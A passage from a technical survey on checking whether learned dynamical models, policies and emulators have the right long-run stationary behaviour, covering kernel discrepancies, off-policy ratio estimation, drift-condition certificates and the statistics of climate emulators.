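The loss adds up |ρ(x)| over a set of states called probing points. This is closely related to the KDS. Integration by parts moves the derivatives in the KDS from the kernel to the density, and gives

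KDS = E[ρ(X)ρ(X′)k(X, X′)]

The KDS averages the residual over neighbouring states, so positive and negative errors can cancel. Lu and colleagues' loss avoids this, but it needs an estimate of the score and its derivatives.

Lu and colleagues estimate the score by placing a small normal distribution on each data point and adding these up. This blurs the data slightly, which biases the fitted dynamics. For example, if the true system has drift −x and a standard normal distribution, and each small normal has standard deviation 0.3, the blurred data have variance 1.09, and a linear model with the correct noise fits best with drift −0.92x. They acknowledge that the accuracy of the parameters depends heavily on the accuracy of the score.

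Different systems can share a stationary distribution, so they also prove a necessary and sufficient condition for the parameters to be unique. It applies to drifts of the form

b(x) = v(x) + Θu(x)

where v and u are known functions and Θ is a matrix of unknown parameters. The residual is then linear in Θ, so each probing point supplies one linear equation. A set of parameters that solves all the equations is unique if there are as many independent equations as unknowns. In the rotating model, the coefficient of ω is zero at every state, so no number of probing points can determine the rotation speed.

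Their first test system was a noisy version of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. Without noise, its long-run distribution is a fractal and has no score. Using 5,000 probing points and eight random starting guesses, they recovered all three unknown parameters each time. The second system was a gene network with 21 unknown parameters, in which three genes respond to one another and to four oscillating variables. They recovered most of the parameters, with small errors in two.

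These are demanding tests, since neither system is reversible and the data don't record the order of the observations. But in both cases the model's equations were correct and only the parameter values were unknown. If the true system lies outside the model family, a unique best fit can still have the wrong long-run behaviour. A neural network drift is usually not linear in its parameters, so the uniqueness condition does not apply.

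Lu and colleagues also use the loss to fit a density to fixed dynamics. For a noisy system that moves around a loop, the fitted density formed a ring, as expected. A certifier could use this method to estimate a learned model's stationary distribution and compare it with the target. The estimate would need its own error bound, because a small residual has the same weaknesses as a small KDS.

### Counting false acceptances

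A direct experiment would be to build systems with known faults, apply a fixed pass rule, and count how many pass. The examples in this and earlier sections show why this count matters. They all have a standard normal target, and the KDS uses a Gaussian kernel of length 1.

| Model | Long-run behaviour | KDS | Passes if the limit is 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct except for a small shift | Mean off by 0.03 | 0.00017 | No |
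| Slow, with the wrong mean | Mean off by 1 | 0.00002 | Yes |
| Slow and unstable | No stationary distribution | 0.00002 | Yes |
| Narrow trap near zero | Half the time in the trap | 0.00003 | Yes |
| Second mode at 10 | 99 per cent of the time around 10 | Below 0.00000001 | Yes |

The rule rejects the only nearly correct model and accepts the other four. These results show that severe false acceptances are possible, but not how often they occur in practice, because the theory predicts where the KDS is weak and so made these models easy to choose.

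Sampling error would make the rule worse. The table gives exact values, but with 1,000 reference states the estimate for a perfect model running at normal speed varies by roughly 0.003, so a perfect model could easily exceed the limit. The slow models would still pass, because slowing a model shrinks the sampling error along with the KDS.

To run the experiment properly, a tester would first define unacceptable behaviour, such as spending more than 1 per cent of the time in a forbidden region. The tester would then choose the kernel, the number of samples, a correction for speed and the limit before seeing any results. The tester can easily build a diffusion with a known answer by picking a stationary density that breaks the rule and using the general formula given earlier to find a drift that preserves it. Unstable systems have no stationary density, so the tester would have to construct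 them separately.

Testers should report the false-acceptance rate separately for each type of fault, because an overall rate depends on how many systems of each type they include. If none of 300 independently generated systems with a given fault passes, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the false-acceptance rate for systems generated that way is below 1 per cent. The experiment should also include acceptable systems, some of them with circulation, because a test that rejects everything has no false acceptances.

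Hand-built faults may differ from those that training produces, so a second group should be models trained to minimise the discrepancy, with different starting weights, kernels and amounts of data. One-variable models are a good starting point because their stationary densities have an explicit formula. In 20 dimensions, the tester would need long simulations from many starting states and could still miss a rare transition.

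Researchers could run a first version on the existing benchmarks with little extra work. For every fitted model, they could record the KDS on fresh samples from each training intervention and the Wasserstein distance from a long simulation of the same intervention. Including the models they normally discard during tuning would be especially useful, because those are the most likely to combine a small discrepancy with the wrong long-run behaviour.

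## Learned policies: estimates from data and proofs over all states

Researchers could simulate the diffusions in those benchmarks as often as they liked, but the developers of a new policy often have only a log of what an older policy did in the same environment. Predicting the new policy's average reward from such a log is called off-policy evaluation. In the long run, that average depends on how often the new policy visits each state, so several methods estimate the policy's stationary distribution. They use the discrete-time condition that one step of the dynamics leaves every average under this distribution unchanged.

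These estimates are reliable only for states that the log covers. Other work proves statements about every state in a region, usually that a policy will reach some set of states or stay in it. Such proofs could supply the mixing bound needed to certify long-run behaviour from a small discrepancy.

### Estimating a stationary distribution from another policy's log

The older approach, importance sampling, weights each logged trajectory by the product of the ratios β(a, s) over its steps. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of the logged action a in state s, divided by the old policy's probability. The weighted average reward is correct in expectation, but its variance can grow exponentially with the trajectory's length.

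*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a ring of states. The old policy steps clockwise with a fixed probability, and the new policy steps counterclockwise with the same probability. If that probability is 0.6, the mean square of the weight is 1.17 after one step and about five million after 100. Yet both policies visit every state equally often, so the state frequencies need no correction.

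Their method therefore weights single states. If d₀ and d are the stationary distributions of the old and new policies, the unknown is the ratio w = d/d₀. For a logged transition from s to s′ by action a, define

Δ = w(s)β(a, s) − w(s′)

The function w is correct, up to a constant factor, if and only if E[Δ f(s′)] = 0 for every function f. This is the discrete-time stationarity condition for the distribution w d₀. This method solves for the distribution that the dynamics preserve, whereas the dynamics-side test checks whether they preserve a given distribution.

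Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The old policy chooses each action half the time, so it visits both states equally often. The new policy switches from state 1 with probability 0.7 and from state 2 with probability 0.4, which reproduces Roberts and Rosenthal's two-state chain. Among logged transitions that end in state 1, half are stays with β = 0.6 and half are switches with β = 0.8. The correct weights are w(1) = 8/11 and w(2) = 14/11, and they satisfy the condition because

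½(0.6 × 8/11 + 0.8 × 14/11) = 8/11

Multiplying the weights by the old frequencies, each one half, gives the new policy's correct long-run shares, 4/11 and 7/11, without running it.

### Why the loss pairs independent transitions

The condition requires Δ to average zero among all transitions that end in the same state, but individual values of Δ can still vary. Minimising the average of Δ² would therefore penalise this variation as well as the error in w. In the two-state example, this would give state 1 a share of 42 per cent instead of 36 per cent, no matter how much data the log contained.

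One way to remove the bias is to collect two independent transitions that end in the same state and multiply their values of Δ. In a continuous state space, a log almost never contains such a pair. Liu, Tang and colleagues instead search for the worst test function f in the unit ball of an RKHS, which gives the loss

E[Δ Δ̄ k(s′, s̄′)]

where the bars mark a second, independent transition. Since the random variation in the two transitions is independent, it averages out of the product. The kernel k lets transitions with similar end states stand in for transitions with identical ones. As in the V-statistic, self-pairs bring back a small bias.

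Feng, Li and Liu (2019), in *A Kernel Loss for Solving the Bellman Equation*, apply the same idea to value functions. A value function v(s) is the expected sum of future rewards from state s, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ < 1. It satisfies the Bellman equation

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward. If the reward is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, (1 − γ)v(s) is the discounted share of time spent in collisions. Squaring the error on each logged transition again adds a variance term, and multiplying the errors of independent transitions removes it. Their loss is zero only for the correct value function, provided that the data distribution gives positive probability to every state.

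The method in *Black-box Off-policy Estimation for Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mousavi, Li and colleagues, 2020) doesn't require the old policy to be known or its log to have reached a stationary distribution, as the 2018 method did. It weights the logged state-action pairs directly. The loss is the MMD between the weighted pairs and their weighted successors, with the new policy choosing each successor's action. The paper proves that if the new policy has only one stationary distribution, the exact loss is zero only when the weighted distribution equals it. The exact loss also equals an MMD between the weighted distribution and the stationary one. The kernel of that MMD is the four-term expression from the discrete-time dynamics-side test, averaged over the possible successors. It is the discrete-time counterpart of the Stein kernel.

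### The experiments

Liu, Tang and colleagues used a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, with 2,000 states. The new policy came from 1,000 rounds of training. The old one was either the version from round 950 or a mixture of that version and the new policy. The estimated rewards were almost as accurate as those from running the new policy itself. With so few states, the researchers could also compare the estimated and true stationary probabilities for each state, and these agreed well.

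In a traffic simulator and on a pendulum with three state variables, only the average reward could be checked. The method generally beat importance sampling on these tasks, and its advantage grew as trajectories got longer.

Mousavi and colleagues first tested their method on a three-state problem with about 200,000 logged transitions, divided into trajectories of 4 to 128 steps. The 2018 method did poorly on short trajectories, while the accuracy of their method did not depend on trajectory length. They then tested it on four standard control tasks with up to six state variables, repeating each experiment 20 times. It was the most accurate method on three tasks and about as accurate as the 2018 method on the fourth.

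These control tasks were relatively easy in two respects. The old policy mixed a near-optimal policy and a random one in proportions 0.7 to 0.3, and the new policy mixed them 0.9 to 0.1, so the log covered the new policy's states well. Each episode also ended with a reset to a random starting state. Frequent resets remove the influence of earlier states, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow mixing.

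Feng and colleagues tested value functions on a five-state problem with 2,000 transitions. Minimising the kernel loss led to the correct answer, minimising squared one-transition errors led to a wrong one, and two standard methods diverged. With a neural network on the Puddle World task, the kernel loss also tracked the true error much better than the squared loss did. They suggest that kernel hypothesis tests could check whether a value function is correct, but leave this for future work.

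### Solving for the limit instead of waiting for it

These methods can estimate a long-run distribution that no logged run has reached. For example, the slow robot switches between its good and bad states with probability 0.0001 per step. If a log contains 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, half starting in each state, only about one run in ten includes a switch, but the whole log contains about 50 in each direction. The ratio of the two switching rates gives a long-run share of 50 per cent for each state, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A sample-side test on the same runs would mostly measure how the tester chose the starting states.

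Discounting removes the mixing problem but changes the question. Liu, Tang and colleagues point out that the discounted distribution is the stationary distribution of a modified chain, which restarts with probability 1 − γ at each step. The restarts supply the mixing bound ρ = γ, so mixing needs no separate proof. But with γ = 0.99, the chain restarts every 100 steps on average. If the slow robot starts in its good state, its discounted share of time in the bad state is 0.97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the long run.

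Later work has extended both versions. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) describes DualDICE, which estimates discounted ratios without knowing the old policy, and CoinDICE, which adds confidence intervals. It also explains that if the process mixes geometrically, the stationary ratio does not grow with the length of the run, so the approach avoids the exponential growth of importance weights. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) first estimates two simpler ratios. One compares the starting distribution with the log, and the other compares the log with itself after one step of the new policy. It then holds both fixed while repeatedly updating the discounted ratio.

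### What the estimates assume

The most important assumption is coverage. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses these ratios to train policies under safety constraints. It states the assumption as absolute continuity: any set of state-action pairs with zero probability in the data must also have zero probability under the new policy. Otherwise the ratio does not exist. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to zero wherever the data distribution is zero. This prevents a learner from extrapolating, but a tester who did the same would estimate that the new policy spends no time in states missing from the data.

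Testers who know both policies' action probabilities can detect some gaps in the data by checking whether the ratios β average 1 in each state under the old policy. If the new policy chooses some action with probability 0.1 and the old one never does, the ratios average only 0.9. This check can find missing actions, but not states that the old policy rarely visits. Suppose the new policy would spend 5 per cent of its time in a corridor where the old one spends 0.001 per cent. A log of 10,000 independent states has a 90 per cent chance of containing none from the corridor. If one does appear, its correct weight is 5,000, so it dominates the estimate. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* mentions clipping extreme ratios for numerical stability, but the estimate would then omit much of the time spent in the corridor.

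The environment must also stay the same. The ratios β correct for different choices of action, but not for a worn gripper or for customers who have changed their habits since the developers collected the log.

The state must include the new policy's memory. A tester can often reconstruct this memory by feeding the logged observations and actions through the new network. The log must then cover combinations of environment state and memory, which is a much stronger requirement than covering environment states alone. If the environment has hidden variables, the log does not contain the full state, and solving the equation on observations alone can give the wrong distribution.

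### States that the target almost never visits

The dynamics-side test has a similar coverage problem, because its reference states come from the target μ. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a ditch at each step, and μ also gives the ditch a probability of one in a million. Under one policy the robot climbs out at the next step, and under another it never climbs out. In the long run, the robot spends about a millionth of its time in the ditch under the first policy and all of its time there under the second.

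The exact one-step residual is about 10⁻¹² for the first policy and 10⁻⁶ for the second, so both look almost perfect. In general, changing how a policy behaves on a set of states can change the residual by at most the target probability of that set. With 10,000 reference states, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is in the ditch, in which case the test gives no information about what either policy does there.

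### Drift conditions

A proof about the ditch has to examine the ditch itself, however rare it is under the target. The usual tool is a Foster–Lyapunov drift condition. It uses a function V that is never negative and a region C to which the system should return. For some ε > 0, every state x outside C must satisfy

E[V(X₁) | X₀ = x] ≤ V(x) − ε

Since V falls by at least ε per step on average and is never negative, the expected time to reach C from x is at most V(x)/ε. No such V exists for the policy that never leaves the ditch, because V cannot keep falling there.

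For example, suppose a controller with one state variable x gives the next state 0.9x + ω, where the disturbance ω has mean zero and is always between −0.1 and 0.1. Let V(x) = |x| and let C be the interval from −2 to 2. Outside C, the expected value of V falls by 0.1|x| at each step, which is more than 0.2. The expected time to reach C from x = 10 is therefore at most 10/0.2 = 50 steps. The true time is about 16 steps. From any state in C, the next state is between −1.9 and 1.9, so once the system reaches C it stays there forever.

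Drift conditions can also bound long-run frequencies when the system does not stay in C. If V rises by at most c per step on average from states inside C, the long-run share of time in C is at least ε/(ε + c), because V would otherwise eventually become negative. For the slow robot, let V be 10,000 in the bad state and 0 in the good one. V falls by 1 per step on average in the bad state and rises by 1 in the good one, so the robot spends at least half its time in the good state. Swapping the two states gives the same bound for the bad one. Together, the bounds show that the robot spends exactly half its time in each state, which could not be seen from the tiny residual.

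### How a verifier checks every state

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, train a neural network as V. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. They call V a ranking supermartingale because it must fall by at least a fixed amount. They assume that the state space is closed and bounded, that the dynamics and policy are Lipschitz, and that the system cannot leave C once inside.

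A training loss of zero at sampled states would not prove the inequality elsewhere. A verifier therefore checks a stricter inequality on a grid. If every state is within distance τ of a grid point, each grid point x̃ must satisfy

E[V(X₁) | X₀ = x̃] < V(x̃) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state can change the two sides of the original inequality by at most τK in total, so the extra margin ensures that the inequality also holds between grid points. To bound the expectation, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into small cells and computes an upper bound on V in each. Random sampling would give only a statistical estimate. If the check fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed, and training continues with more data from those states.

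In the one-variable example, the closed-loop system has Lipschitz constant 0.9, so K is 1.9 and τ = 0.1 is small enough. Covering the interval from −10 to 10 takes about 100 grid points. The same spacing in ten dimensions would require about 10²⁰ points. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for each verification grows exponentially with dimension.

Neural policies were verified for two systems with two state variables each. One was an inverted pendulum that started near upright and was subject to random disturbances. The runs took 176 seconds for the pendulum and 559 seconds for the other system, which needed a finer grid.

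*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) considers a different requirement, that the system reach a set of goal states without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least ρ. The certificate must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state, and must decrease on average along the way. The probability that it ever reaches 1/(1 − ρ) is then at most 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.999999, the certificate must rise from 1 to a million between the starting and unsafe states, so its Lipschitz constant is large and the grid must be very fine.

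In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) instead represented the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. They also computed tighter Lipschitz constants and refined the grid only where a finer one might help. With these changes, they verified probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

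The systems verified this way are still small. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains certificates for SDEs, reports proofs for geometric Brownian motions, a simple class of random growth processes, with three to five variables. An earlier method had found no valid certificate for them. Its examples of training a controller and certificate together include a two-variable pendulum that had to swing up from near the bottom. A recurrent policy with hundreds of memory variables has far too many dimensions to cover with a grid.

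In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) suggest obtaining certificates from ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that, with a suitable reward and a bound on certain expected waiting times, a policy's value function can be converted into a certificate for requirements such as "if the robot leaves its dock infinitely often, it also recharges infinitely often". Their theorems also apply to continuous state spaces, but their experiments used finite grid worlds, where they could calculate the value functions from the Bellman equations.

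### What a region certificate leaves open

A certificate for a region does not determine how the system behaves inside it. The same V, ε and C that certify the controller above also certify one whose next state is always 1.8 + ω, but the first spends its time near 0 and the second near 1.8. Similarly, a robot proven to recharge infinitely often could still recharge only once in a million steps. A reach-avoid certificate guarantees that the system reaches its goal but does not limit what happens afterwards.

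The proof also applies only to the dynamics given to the verifier. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) studies how to transfer a drift condition from an approximate model to the true system for a fixed policy. If the true next state is always within δ of the model's prediction, the guaranteed fall in V shrinks by at most L_V δ. In the one-variable example, L_V is 1 and the guaranteed fall is 0.2, so V is still guaranteed to fall if the modelling error is always below 0.2. Estimating the dynamics from a log does not bound this error in states that do not appear in the log.

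### Combining a proof with a discrepancy

A region certificate, which proves that the system stays in a bounded region, can already help a test based on samples. It can replace the physical limits assumed in the confidence bound for the KSD, and it rules out runaway states that did not appear in the rollouts.

The dynamics-side test also needs a mixing bound. A standard way to prove one combines a drift condition with a minorisation condition. The drift condition brings the system back to a suitable central region. The minorisation condition requires that, from every state in that region, the next-state distribution shares some minimum amount of probability with one fixed distribution, which reduces the influence of the starting state. *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses a theorem by Hairer and Mattingly that turns the constants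 in the two conditions into an explicit rate.

*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves drift and minorisation conditions for a learned policy that modifies persistence diagrams, which are summaries of the shape of data. With the policy's parameters fixed, the resulting Markov chain has a unique stationary distribution and converges to it geometrically. A certificate would also need a numerical value for the convergence rate.

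In the one-variable example, the rate is easy to find because two copies of the controller that receive the same disturbances move 10 per cent closer at every step. The Wasserstein distance between the target and the stationary distribution is therefore at most ten times the distance one step moves the target. If the target is the stationary distribution shifted by 0.1, one step moves it by 0.01, and the bound gives exactly the true error of 0.1.

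With a kernel discrepancy, the missing constant is the size of the function u from the proof of the diffusion bound. In discrete time, for a quantity h such as 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, u solves Poisson's equation,

u − Ku = h − (the long-run average of h)

where Ku(x) is the average of u one step after x. The error in the average of h is then at most the RKHS norm of u times the one-step MMD. For the slow robot and the kernel that equals 1 only for identical states, the smallest possible norm is about 3,500 and the MMD is 0.00014. Their product is 0.49, which is the true error. Liu, Tang and colleagues prove a closely related result, that their loss bounds the error in the average reward if the test functions include the new policy's value function.

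Neural networks can approximate the functions these arguments require. *Deep Learning for Computing Convergence Rates of Markov Chains* (2024) introduces DCDC, a method for estimating how fast a chain converges. According to *Computable Bounds on Convergence of Markov Chains in Wasserstein Distance* (2023), DCDC trains a network to solve a drift equation and converts the solution into a convergence bound, with examples from queueing and optimisation. Qu, Blanchet and Glynn (2025), in *Deep Learning for Markov Chains*, train networks to find Lyapunov functions and solve Poisson's equation. These methods work from samples, so a certificate would still need a verifier to check the resulting inequalities at every state.

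For a single quantity, a verified u can make the discrepancy unnecessary. If u is bounded and h + Ku − u lies between two numbers at every state, the long-run average of h does too, whatever the target is. For the slow robot, if u is 5,000 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, the expression equals 0.5 in both states, so the long-run share of the bad state is exactly one half. The discrepancy is more useful when the tester wants to compare the whole distribution with reference data, because a single mixing bound then covers many quantities.

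Grid-based verification could supply that bound for systems with a few variables, but a tester can often bound the important frequencies directly in systems that small. For larger policies, the bound would have to come from the structure of the controller, for example a feedback rule that provably makes any two trajectories converge.

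## Learned world models: long rollouts and invariant statistics

A grid-based proof is infeasible for a simulator with thousands of variables, but a tester can start a simulator in any state and run it for as long as necessary, which is rarely possible with a robot. Researchers who build learned simulators of chaotic physical systems, often called emulators, already judge them by long runs. In a chaotic system, small differences between trajectories grow exponentially, so no emulator can follow the true trajectory for long. A good emulator can still visit each kind of state with the right frequency. This literature calls the stationary distribution that describes those frequencies an invariant measure.

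*Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to discard the beginning of a long rollout and compare the rest with a long observed sequence. The comparison may cover the share of time spent in each region, the power spectrum, or the Lyapunov exponents, which are the average rates at which small perturbations grow or shrink. According to *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025), general-purpose forecasting models trained on many kinds of time series usually fail to reproduce a system's long-term statistics.

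### Accurate steps and wrong statistics

In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on Lorenz-63, the noiseless form of the chaotic Lorenz system. Each network learned the equations of motion from 10,000 points, and simulations used steps of 0.01 time units. One network's average velocity error was below 5 per cent at 8,000 test points, but the distribution of states in its long rollout was a Wasserstein distance of 19 from the true distribution. For scale, the system's largest variable ranges over about 50 units.

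They then added a second loss term that penalised errors in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that determines how small perturbations grow over one step. The table gives the Wasserstein distances for three kinds of network.

| Network | Trained on next states only | Trained on next states and Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 19.0 | 0.68 |
| Residual | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.5 | 1.3 |

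The Jacobian term also helped on a 127-variable version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts. The best model trained with the term matched more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10 per cent, compared with two for the best model trained without it.

The first network in the table would also pass a one-step dynamics-side test, because of a bound that Melo, Santiago and Lu (2026) prove in *Learning to Emulate Chaos*. The true system preserves the target μ, so the true next states also follow μ. Pairing each of the emulator's next states with the true next state from the same start is one way to move the emulator's next-state distribution onto μ, so the Wasserstein distance between the two is at most the average one-step error. On the Lorenz-63 attractor, the set of states on which trajectories settle, the state moves roughly one unit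 per step, so an error of 5 per cent is about 0.05 units. The Wasserstein distance and an MMD with a Gaussian kernel of length 1 are therefore both at most about 0.05, while the long-run error is nearly 400 times larger.

Park and colleagues use shadowing theory to explain the benefit of the Jacobian term. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, if the learned map and its derivatives are accurate enough at every state the emulator visits, some true trajectory stays close to the emulator's trajectory for as long as that accuracy lasts. However, this true trajectory may be atypical, with time averages that differ from those of almost every other trajectory, so their theorem assumes that it is typical. They also tested a one-variable map for which this assumption fails, and networks that learned the map and its derivative accurately still had the wrong long-run statistics.

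The theorem requires the emulator's errors to be small along its own rollout. Small errors at test points from the true attractor cannot establish this, because the rollout may leave the attractor.

### Training for the right long-run distribution

Another approach is to include long-run statistics in the training loss. *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tests two versions. One compares the distributions of a few hand-picked quantities, such as local rates of change, using a smoothed Wasserstein distance. The other compares features from a separate network trained to recognise whether two stretches of data came from the same trajectory.

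The experiments used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Lorenz-96, a ring of coupled variables used as a toy model of the atmosphere. On the noisiest Lorenz-96 data, the median error in the histograms fell from 0.215 with ordinary training to 0.057 with the hand-picked quantities and 0.132 with the learned features. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, it fell from 0.390 to 0.172 and 0.193, respectively. This measure favours the method based on hand-picked quantities, because the histograms show the same quantities that its loss was designed to match. With little noise in the data, both methods increased the error in the largest Lyapunov exponent, from 0.013 to 0.050 and 0.065, respectively.

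*DySLIM* (Schiff, Wan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the dynamics-side test. It trains the emulator on an ordinary prediction loss plus the MMD between μ and the distribution that the emulator reaches from μ after a few steps. The prediction loss is needed because a model that leaves every state unchanged makes the MMD term zero.

Schiff and colleagues also used a paired version, which compares the emulator's states with the real system's states after the same number of steps from the same starts. The exact values of the two versions are equal because the real system preserves μ, but their estimates from small batches differ. In high dimensions, they found the unpaired version uninformative because the samples were far apart and covered the attractor sparsely. Their largest experiment was on Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional turbulent fluid flow with 4,096 state variables. In the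 results they report for it, they set the weight of the unpaired version to zero.

The benefit in that experiment depended on the base method. For a model trained on single steps, the error in the distribution of values at individual grid points fell from 0.162 to 0.056. With the strongest base method, it fell only from 0.046 to 0.045. The smoothed Wasserstein distance between whole states, used on smaller systems, no longer distinguished good models from bad ones, so the evaluation relied on simpler statistics.

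Melo and colleagues replace the kernel with neural networks that search for the most revealing test function φ. In one version, the added loss is the largest value of

E[φ(X)] − E[φ(G(X))]

where X follows μ and G is one step of the emulator. This is the discrete-time discrepancy from the dynamics-side test, with a limit on the slope of φ instead of its RKHS norm. The networks learned from a single noisy trajectory. On Kolmogorov flow with noisy data, this loss reduced the histogram error from 0.660 to 0.273, although the one-step error rose from 0.381 to 0.424. On a 60-variable Lorenz-96 system, the largest Lyapunov exponent is 2.334. The emulator trained with this loss had 2.336, compared with 1.615 after ordinary training.

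They also bound the long-run error when a rollout starts from noisy measurements. After k steps, the distance between the rollout's distribution and the observed one is at most the sum of a measurement error, the distance between the true and learned invariant measures, and a term Cρᵏ that shrinks as the influence of the starting distribution fades. The last term requires every starting distribution to converge to the learned invariant measure at this rate. No deterministic chaotic emulator meets this condition, because a run that starts from one exact state is still in one exact state at any later time. The proof needs the condition only for starting distributions blurred by noise, where it is more plausible. A certificate would also need a bound on the distance between the two invariant measures, which the theorem does not provide.

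*Watch your neighbors* (2026) measures that distance by simulation. It runs the true equations and the emulator from the same 5,000 points and tracks the MMD² between their states over time. The MMD² starts at zero, rises, and levels off once the emulator's states settle into their own invariant measure. The height of the plateau measures the long-run error, whereas a one-step discrepancy measures only how fast the curve initially rises. In this comparison, DySLIM had slightly better long-run accuracy than the paper's own method, which trains on neighbouring points.

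A deterministic emulator may be unable to match the statistics of a noisy real system. *TRIE* (Srikishan, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compared deterministic networks with stochastic interpolants, which draw a random next state by simulating a noisy path from the current one. On a 128-point Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system with weak noise, the Wasserstein errors of an interpolant and two standard deterministic networks were all between 0.12 and 0.13. With strong noise, the interpolant's error was 0.23, and the deterministic networks' errors were 0.98 and 1.19. On one of three Kolmogorov flows, however, a deterministic network was slightly more accurate than the interpolant.

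These errors are in summaries of the invariant measure. For Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, the summary was the joint distribution of local slope and curvature, and for Kolmogorov flow it was a spectrum, the strength of the swirling motion at each spatial scale. Shifting each wave in the flow by a separate random amount would destroy the vortices but leave the spectrum unchanged.

### Weather and climate emulators

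Some of the longest rollouts come from emulators of the Earth's climate. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports runs of 1,000 simulated years under a repeating annual cycle of external conditions. The global average amount of water in the atmosphere settled near its reference value of 24.39 mm, with a trend below 0.05 mm per 1,000 years in every run.

Steady averages alone are weak evidence that a model's long-run behaviour is correct. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) examines long rollouts from nine weather models. One, Pangu, stopped reproducing the seasons and collapsed to an unchanging global state, after which none of its averages drifted. This probably happened because it receives no information about the time of year. In other models, small-scale detail faded or grew into artefacts.

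A model can also get the average right and the variability wrong. Aggarwal, Watson-Parris and Chapman (2026), in *FASST*, coupled a learned atmosphere and learned sea ice to a conventional ocean model for 140 simulated years. The mean sea-surface temperature was 291.30 K, against 291.25 K in a physical climate model. But temperature swings in the El Niño region of the Pacific had an amplitude of only 0.62 K, against 1.02 K in the physical model. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (2026) reports an emulator that closely reproduces long-term behaviour, including El Niño, but struggles with the rarest and most extreme rainfall, which matters most for planning flood defences.

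A formal stationarity test would have to allow for the seasons, because the distribution over weather states changes through the year. The tester could compare states on the same date each year, but a 1,000-year run would then supply only 1,000 states.

### What a Stein test would need from a world model

These results are for simulators of physical systems and may not hold for models that generate video or predict latent vectors (the compressed codes that a network computes from its input). The requirements of a Stein test are also harder to meet for such models.

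A world model that advances in discrete steps has no drift, and a sample-side test needs the target's score, which nobody can write down for video or weather. Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (2025), in *Thermalizer*, trained a diffusion model that implicitly estimates the score of a turbulent system's invariant measure. They used it to remove errors during rollouts, which kept predictions stable for about ten times longer. A tester could also use such an estimate, although its error would bias the KSD. The test should not reuse the score that corrected the rollout, because any fault in that score would affect both. The scores computed by a video diffusion model are for the next frame given the previous ones, not for the long-run distribution. The score is easier to estimate for latent vectors because they have fewer dimensions. The one-step MMD does not need a score.

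A deterministic emulator has no noise to make its stationary distribution unique. A generator that decodes a random latent vector can vary only among the images its decoder can produce, so its noise may cover every direction of the latent space but not of pixel space. One-step samples do not test whether the stationary distribution is unique.

The state must also be Markov. If a video model predicts each frame from the previous 64, its state is the whole window. With colour frames of 256 × 256 pixels, the window contains about 12.6 million numbers. Comparing single frames would not be enough, because a model that repeats its last frame forever would pass. That model would fail a comparison of two-frame windows, since consecutive frames of real video usually differ.

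One-step samples are easy to obtain for such a model. The tester takes a recorded window, generates the next frame and drops the oldest. If the distribution of 64-frame windows stays exactly the same, the generated frame has the right distribution given the 63 frames before it. But only one frame in 64 is new, so an error may be hard to detect until the model has replaced the whole window after 64 steps. A latent state can be much smaller than the window, provided it is still Markov.

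Most theorems about the KSD also require a target density that is positive everywhere. Natural images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, and the long-run distribution of a noiseless chaotic system such as Lorenz-63 typically has no density. An encoder can spread images more evenly over a latent space, but it may discard something important, such as a small warning light. A latent test then cannot detect that the simulator leaves the light on permanently. Melo and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance between two encoded distributions is at most the encoder's Lipschitz constant times the original distance. There is no general bound in the other direction. One-step MMD tests do not need a density, in pixel space or in latent space.

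Srikishan and colleagues ran an interpolant in a learned latent space, which cut the time to generate one state of the Kolmogorov flow from 1.7 to 0.14 seconds. After they decoded the states back to the full grid, the error in the spectrum was several times larger than without compression. A test on the latent vectors alone could have missed the part of this error that came from the encoder and decoder.

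The last requirement is enough independent samples. *HealDA* (2026) notes that 20 years of weather data contain only 7,300 days. Rollouts are much easier to produce. The coupled atmosphere-ocean emulator in *SamudrACE* (Duncan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 150 years of output from a physical model and can simulate 1,500 years per day on one graphics processor. But extra rollouts cannot make up for scarce reference data, and one-step samples add no independent starting states.

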